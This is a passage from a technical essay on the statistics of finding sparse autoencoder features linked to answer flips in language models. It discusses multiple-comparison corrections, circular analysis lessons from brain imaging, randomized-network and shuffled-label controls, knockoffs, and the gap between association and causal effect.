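where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second keeps most activations at zero. The list is much longer than the hidden state. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers, one published autoencoder has 16,384 features. Researchers use these features because many of them seem to stand for one recognisable thing, such as medical language.

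*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes how researchers usually search for features. They record how strongly each feature fires on many prompts, then rank the features by their correlation with some behaviour or by the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts. They read the texts that most strongly activate each of the top few features and give each feature a name. Often they also remove or amplify a feature to see whether the behaviour changes.

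Features can also be ranked without using right and wrong answers. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning by learning a single set of features for both. It ranked the features by how much longer their directions were in one model than in the other, kept the top three, and tested them by steering the model on unrelated prompts. Noise in single answers can't affect this ranking, but it affects every step of a ranking based on flipped items.

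### A search with nothing to find

Suppose a researcher has 100 flipped items, 100 unflipped items and 16,384 independent features, none of which has anything to do with flipping. If each feature is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1{100}+\tfrac1{100}}\approx0.14.$$

About 819 features will pass the usual 5% threshold. The largest difference will typically be about 4.1 standard errors, or 0.58 standard deviations. On 200 new items, the expected difference for that feature is zero.

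The result would look convincing. Tested alone, the top feature would have a p-value of about 0.00004. The sum of the ten best features would separate flipped from unflipped items with roughly 80% accuracy, but only on the items used to find them. The researcher could probably name the features too, because what a feature responds to doesn't depend on which items flipped. For the same reason, a sensible name isn't evidence that a feature is related to flips.

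The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of features. A feature must then differ by 0.66 standard deviations to pass, and the chance of even one false alarm is 5%. But a feature with a real difference of half a standard deviation would pass only about one time in eight. Without the correction, it would typically rank around seventh, behind several features whose differences are due to chance. The researcher would need about 240 items in each group to give this feature an 80% chance of passing.

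Flips are also unreliable labels. Xu and Wu checked single-answer flips against 50 answers per model and confirmed just over half. If half of the flipped items flipped by chance and otherwise resemble the unflipped ones, the difference shrinks to a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researcher needs about 970 items in each group.

### The warning from brain imaging

A brain scan measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers search for the ones that respond to a task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a well-known 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested.

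Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positives in the salmon study. It doesn't prevent circular analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Chris Baker and colleagues criticised in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Selection is harmless if it is independent of the result being tested. For example, a researcher can safely keep the features that fire most on average if they ignore which items flipped.

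Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because published correlations between brain activity and personality were too high. Personality scores rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel measurements rarely above 0.7. By the attenuation formula in the section on irrelevant text, even a perfect relationship should then produce a measured correlation of only about 0.74. Many published values were higher, including one of 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the team had chosen voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported that correlation in the same data.

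Large correlations arise easily by chance in small samples. With 13 people, as in one of the studies they cite, the largest correlation among 40,000 unrelated and independent measurements would be about 0.9. A real scan would give a somewhat lower figure because neighbouring voxels aren't independent. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's group found the practice in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in a year.

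Selecting on one comparison can also distort another. A simulation from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, has four conditions, A to D, in which A and B have exactly the same effect. Choosing a region because it responds more to A than to D makes A look significantly stronger than B. The chosen region tends to be one where noise raised A, and that noise also affects the comparison with B. Choosing the region using independent data removes the difference.

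The same would happen if a researcher found the top feature in the example and then tested it by comparing the original flipped items with 100 fresh unflipped ones. About half of the chance difference of 0.58 came from the flipped items, so a difference of about 0.29 would remain. That is enough to pass a 5% test about half the time, so the test needs new items in both groups.

Circular analysis can involve grouping data as well as choosing variables. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall response to a treatment. If researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the less active ones seem to become more active and the more active ones less so. Cacioli's analysis had the same weakness because it sorted test items by their old scores.

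### Networks that have learned nothing

Language models allow a control that has no equivalent in brain research, because anyone can build a model with the same structure and random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network, which gives a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ such as prediction accuracy, and then to $B$ randomized networks. The p-value is

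$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomized networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies the test to *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized copies. A randomized network still passes on information about which words a text contains, and that is often enough to make the prediction.

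One finding that did survive is that a probe can estimate a place's coordinates from its name in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The model's input representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the randomized one.

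For flips, the test would show whether the features of an untrained network separate the flipped items just as well. If they do, the difference probably lies in the wording or length of the items. Each randomized network must go through the same search for its best feature, because otherwise the researcher would be comparing the best of 16,384 features with features that nobody had selected. Even then, a trained model may have learned to represent its own uncertainty, and a feature that tracks uncertainty could easily pass the test.

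### Features that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough check of features chosen by outcome. They selected features that predict wrong answers, not flips. They tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice datasets, presenting each question in three layouts and with the options in several orders. They used about 60% of the questions to find features, 20% to validate them and 20% for the final test.

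The features did predict errors. At the last token of the prompt, a classifier built on them gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one about 71.5% of the time. But choosing the features carefully hardly mattered. The researchers adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, to pick 100 features for predicting errors. Those features scored 77.5%, while 100 randomly chosen active features scored 76.1%. Information about errors seems to be spread over so many features that almost any hundred can be used to predict them.

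Much of that information may be about the model's uncertainty. The features explained 28.5% of the variation in how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, but only 11.7% of the variation in the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.

One of the tests predicts errors only among items with a low lead, but that does not rule this out. The lead is negative whenever the model is wrong, so the low-lead group contains every wrong answer along with the right answers that had a small positive lead. On the test questions, the smaller model was wrong 56% of the time, and in more than 90% of those cases it gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. A feature that tracks uncertainty would therefore help to separate the uncertain right answers in this group from the mostly confident wrong ones, and could account for some or all of the 70.6% that the classifier scored.

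Nourbakhsh and colleagues then screened out features that might reflect the format of the test. They scored each feature on how much its activation depended on the letter of the right answer, the layout of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on any of these four scores. A feature also had to predict errors in at least two datasets, mostly in the same direction.

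| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Some evidence of predicting errors or uncertainty | 81,304 |
| Passed the screens | 2,205 |
| Strongest evidence | 300 |
| Direction favours the right answer or its main rival | 55 |

(The first row counts features from eight autoencoders, at two layers of each model.)

Because each screen uses a percentile cutoff, it removes a fifth of the features whether format affects all of them or barely affects any. Of the final 55 features, 26 still had a label warning of a format or topic effect.

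To test whether the survivors influence answers, the researchers changed one feature at a time on new questions. If $r$ is the hidden state, $a$ the feature's activation and $d$ its direction, the edited state is

$$r'=r+(\tau-a)\,d.$$

Setting $\tau$ to zero removes the feature. They also set $\tau$ to the feature's average and to one, two and four standard deviations above the feature's actual value. As a control, they made the same five changes to randomly chosen features that were active in the same data. The table gives the results for features read from the text of the question and the options.

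| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the lead, ignoring direction | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Edits that corrected an answer | 35 | 8 |
| Edits that spoiled an answer | 36 | 13 |

Editing the selected features corrected a wrong answer about three times as often as editing the random ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. However, the 35 corrections from selected features involve only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, because several of the five edits often corrected the same answer. The 8 corrections from random features each involve a different combination. Counting each combination once, the selected features corrected about 0.38% of the wrong answers and the random ones about 0.29%. Most of the selected features' advantage therefore comes from corrections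 that recur at several edit strengths. Editing the selected features also made as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

Among features read from the last token of the prompt, the selected ones moved the lead by 0.154, less than the 0.237 for random features. The selected features' effects were also no more consistent in direction across layouts and option orders than those of random features. Nourbakhsh's team conclude that the features influence the competition between answers but don't explain why the model errs.

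The particular features may not apply to flips, because these errors were mostly confident, while flips occur mostly where the model is nearly undecided. Wrong answers scored from a model's fixed preferences are also more reliable labels than flips from single sampled answers. The gap between predicting an outcome and controlling it does apply to flips, and it should be at least as large when the outcome depends partly on chance.

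### Choosing the random features

A random feature is a fair control only if it is about as active as the selected one. The features that HalluSAE chose moved the lead by 1.76 on average, about eleven times as much as Nourbakhsh's selection at the same token. But they fired on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for Nourbakhsh's selected and random features, and they corrected no more answers. Without a control that fires equally often, we can't tell how much of their larger effect comes from firing more often. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match their random features exactly on frequency or edit size. After they adjusted for such differences, the selected features still moved the lead more than the random ones when read from the options, but not clearly more when read from the question.

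*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) uses matched features in a study that does involve flips. Three models judged how urgently 60 patients needed care, once by choosing a letter and once in free text. The study tested whether features for medical content responded differently to the two formats, and compared them with 30 random features of similar strength. It chose the medical features by contrasting medical with non-medical prompts, so grouping the cases afterwards by whether the answer flipped was not circular.

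The study also shows that a search may have few flips to work with. For natural, conversational descriptions, the published accuracies and p-values imply that Gemma 3 4B answered 14 cases correctly only in free text and 4 only with letters. For Gemma 3 12B, the counts were 0 and 6. A search through 16,384 features could not reliably find a modest difference with so few flips.

### New items and shuffled labels

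Testing on held-out items removes circularity but leaves fewer items for the search. If the researcher in the example searches half of the 200 items and tests on the other half, the largest chance difference among the useless features will be about 0.82 standard deviations in the search. A feature with a real difference of half a standard deviation would then typically rank about 200th. If the researcher tests only the top three, they will almost certainly miss that feature, and will correctly find that the three don't replicate.

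Shuffling the labels uses every item. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "flipped" and "unflipped", repeats the search and records the largest difference, then does this many times. The largest difference in the real data must exceed those from 95% of the shuffles. In the example, this again requires a difference of about 0.66. Real features often fire together, which makes the largest differences from the shuffles smaller, so the method can detect weaker effects than Bonferroni's correction can.

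The researcher has to repeat the whole search after every shuffle of the labels. If they keep the feature they originally selected and shuffle the labels only for the final test, the top feature in the example still gets a p-value near 0.00004. If they select the top feature again after each shuffle, the p-value will typically be around 0.5.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from Gemma 3 4B's hidden state in one format, whether its answer would flip in another. They tested each classifier only on cases it hadn't seen, and repeated the full procedure, including the fitting, on 1,000 shuffled sets of labels for each of ten layers. They report that the hidden state predicts flips. A researcher who wanted to single out the best of the ten layers would also need to compare it with the best layer in each shuffle.

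### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method that gives each feature its own control. A *knockoff* is an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but is generated without looking at the labels. The researcher fits one classifier to the features and their knockoffs together and calculates

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

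where $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff. For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above $t$. The method selects features above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

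where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar took an autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and kept the 512 that fired most strongly on 4,096 film-review phrases. This filter ignored whether the phrases were positive or negative, so it introduced no circularity. With $q$ at 10%, the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative values.

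A feature can carry information about sentiment and still miss the threshold, so the results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the 512 features are informative and the rest are noise. Of the 512, 332 had positive values and at most 180 had negative ones. Useless features split evenly between the two, so the surplus of about 152 is a rough lower limit on the number of informative features, and it exceeds the 129 that passed. The paper is also wrong to call the features with the most negative values "actively misleading". Useless features produce such values by chance, and the method relies on those values to set its threshold.

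The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but an autoencoder's features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of the phrases. A useless sparse feature and its normally distributed knockoff aren't interchangeable, so the 10% limit may not hold. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% doesn't show whether the limit holds, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training phrases. If the classifier used all 1,024 features and knockoffs, as the main text indicates, an unrestricted linear fit would reach about 72% on those phrases even with random labels.

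Knockoffs are suited to outcomes that many features contribute to. The numerator is always at least 1, so with $q$ at 10% the method must select at least ten features or none. If one or two features account for a set of flips, it will report nothing.

### From association to cause

A feature that passes all these tests is associated with the outcome, but changing it may not change the outcome. Guo and colleagues prove that the association is generally not enough to tell whether it will. Ordinary prompts show how the model's output varies over the hidden states those prompts produce, but an edit can push the hidden state in a direction along which those states don't vary. Two models could then give the same output on every ordinary prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways.

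In one example, picked after the fact, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter of the size.

The remedy is inexpensive for anyone with access to the model's parameters. If an edit changes the hidden state $H$ by $\Delta(H)$ and $F$ is the model's output, the average effect of a small edit is approximately

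$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the hidden state, and computing it takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, this formula correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from the association were right in 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance, perhaps partly because a classifier that reads only the last token predicts no change for features that fire earlier.

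*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often association and cause agree for features that fire mostly just before a particular word. A feature passed the test if that word was more than four times as common where the feature fired as in the text overall. The test rejected all 16 useless features that the researchers constructed, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

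They then took the 150 features that passed most strongly in each of four layers of two Pythia models, and removed each one on text not used in the selection. They counted a feature as supported if removing it harmed predictions of its own word significantly more than other predictions. For 405 features, they had enough text and could find other features with similar firing rates and strengths. Of these 405 features, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of the matched ones.

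The matched features were rather easy to beat. A feature with no effect would pass such a test about 2.5% of the time by chance. The matched features passed less often than that, probably because each was tied to some other word and removing it did damage there.

Some of the other 55% may still have a causal role, because the test misses some real effects. To measure how many it misses, the researchers also tested directions they had constructed to influence the word in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the selected features. In the larger model, it often gave the wrong result for the constructed directions, so failing it there is only weak evidence against a feature. A different test, which amplified features where they were normally silent, supported 65% of the selected features. So a selection rule that rejects every useless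 feature can avoid obvious mistakes, but we still don't know how many of the features it accepts do what their names suggest.

### Features that track uncertainty

None of these checks can distinguish a feature connected with the change between two models from one that fires whenever the model is unsure. When the first section compared two identical models, coin-toss items made up 69% of the flips but only about 19% of the unflipped items. A feature that is one standard deviation more active on coin-toss items than on the rest would therefore be, on average, about half a standard deviation more active on flipped items than on unflipped ones, even though the models are the same.

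In a new sample of 100 flipped and 100 unflipped items, this feature would pass a 5% test about nine times in ten. Shuffled labels and knockoffs wouldn't screen it out either, because they protect against chance associations and this one is real. Removing the feature from the model might even change the answers, because a small change can flip a near-tie.

Two comparisons could isolate the change between models. Both are proposals here, and neither comes from a published study of autoencoder features.

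One option is to match flipped items with unflipped ones of equal correctness probability, as in the first section. For negative flips, the researcher would take items that the first model answered correctly, group them by how often it gets them right in a separate set of answers, and compare the items in each group that the second model got wrong with those it got right. A feature that only tracks uncertainty should then show no difference, while features that mark items whose probability actually changed should still show one. The matching has to be close. With 20 answers per item, the estimated probability for an item the model gets right half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some difference in uncertainty would remain.

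The other is to search for features of flips between two runs of one model. Both runs start from the same prompt, so apart from rounding, every feature has the same activation until the model picks its first word. A feature measured before then can't explain why one run succeeded and the other failed. If it separates these flips from unflipped items, it marks items on which the model is inconsistent. The researcher would subtract this difference in activation from the one found for flips between the two models. For the feature in the example, both differences are about half a standard deviation, so nothing remains. The two models may be inconsistent on different items, so the baseline should include reruns of both. The subtraction also adds noise, so the same precision takes about twice as many flips.

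If a compressed model's answers don't vary between runs, the researcher would match items on the original model's lead, as in the section on compression. Instead of rerunning the model, they would make a second compressed copy with different calibration data to find which features mark answers that almost any small disturbance can change.
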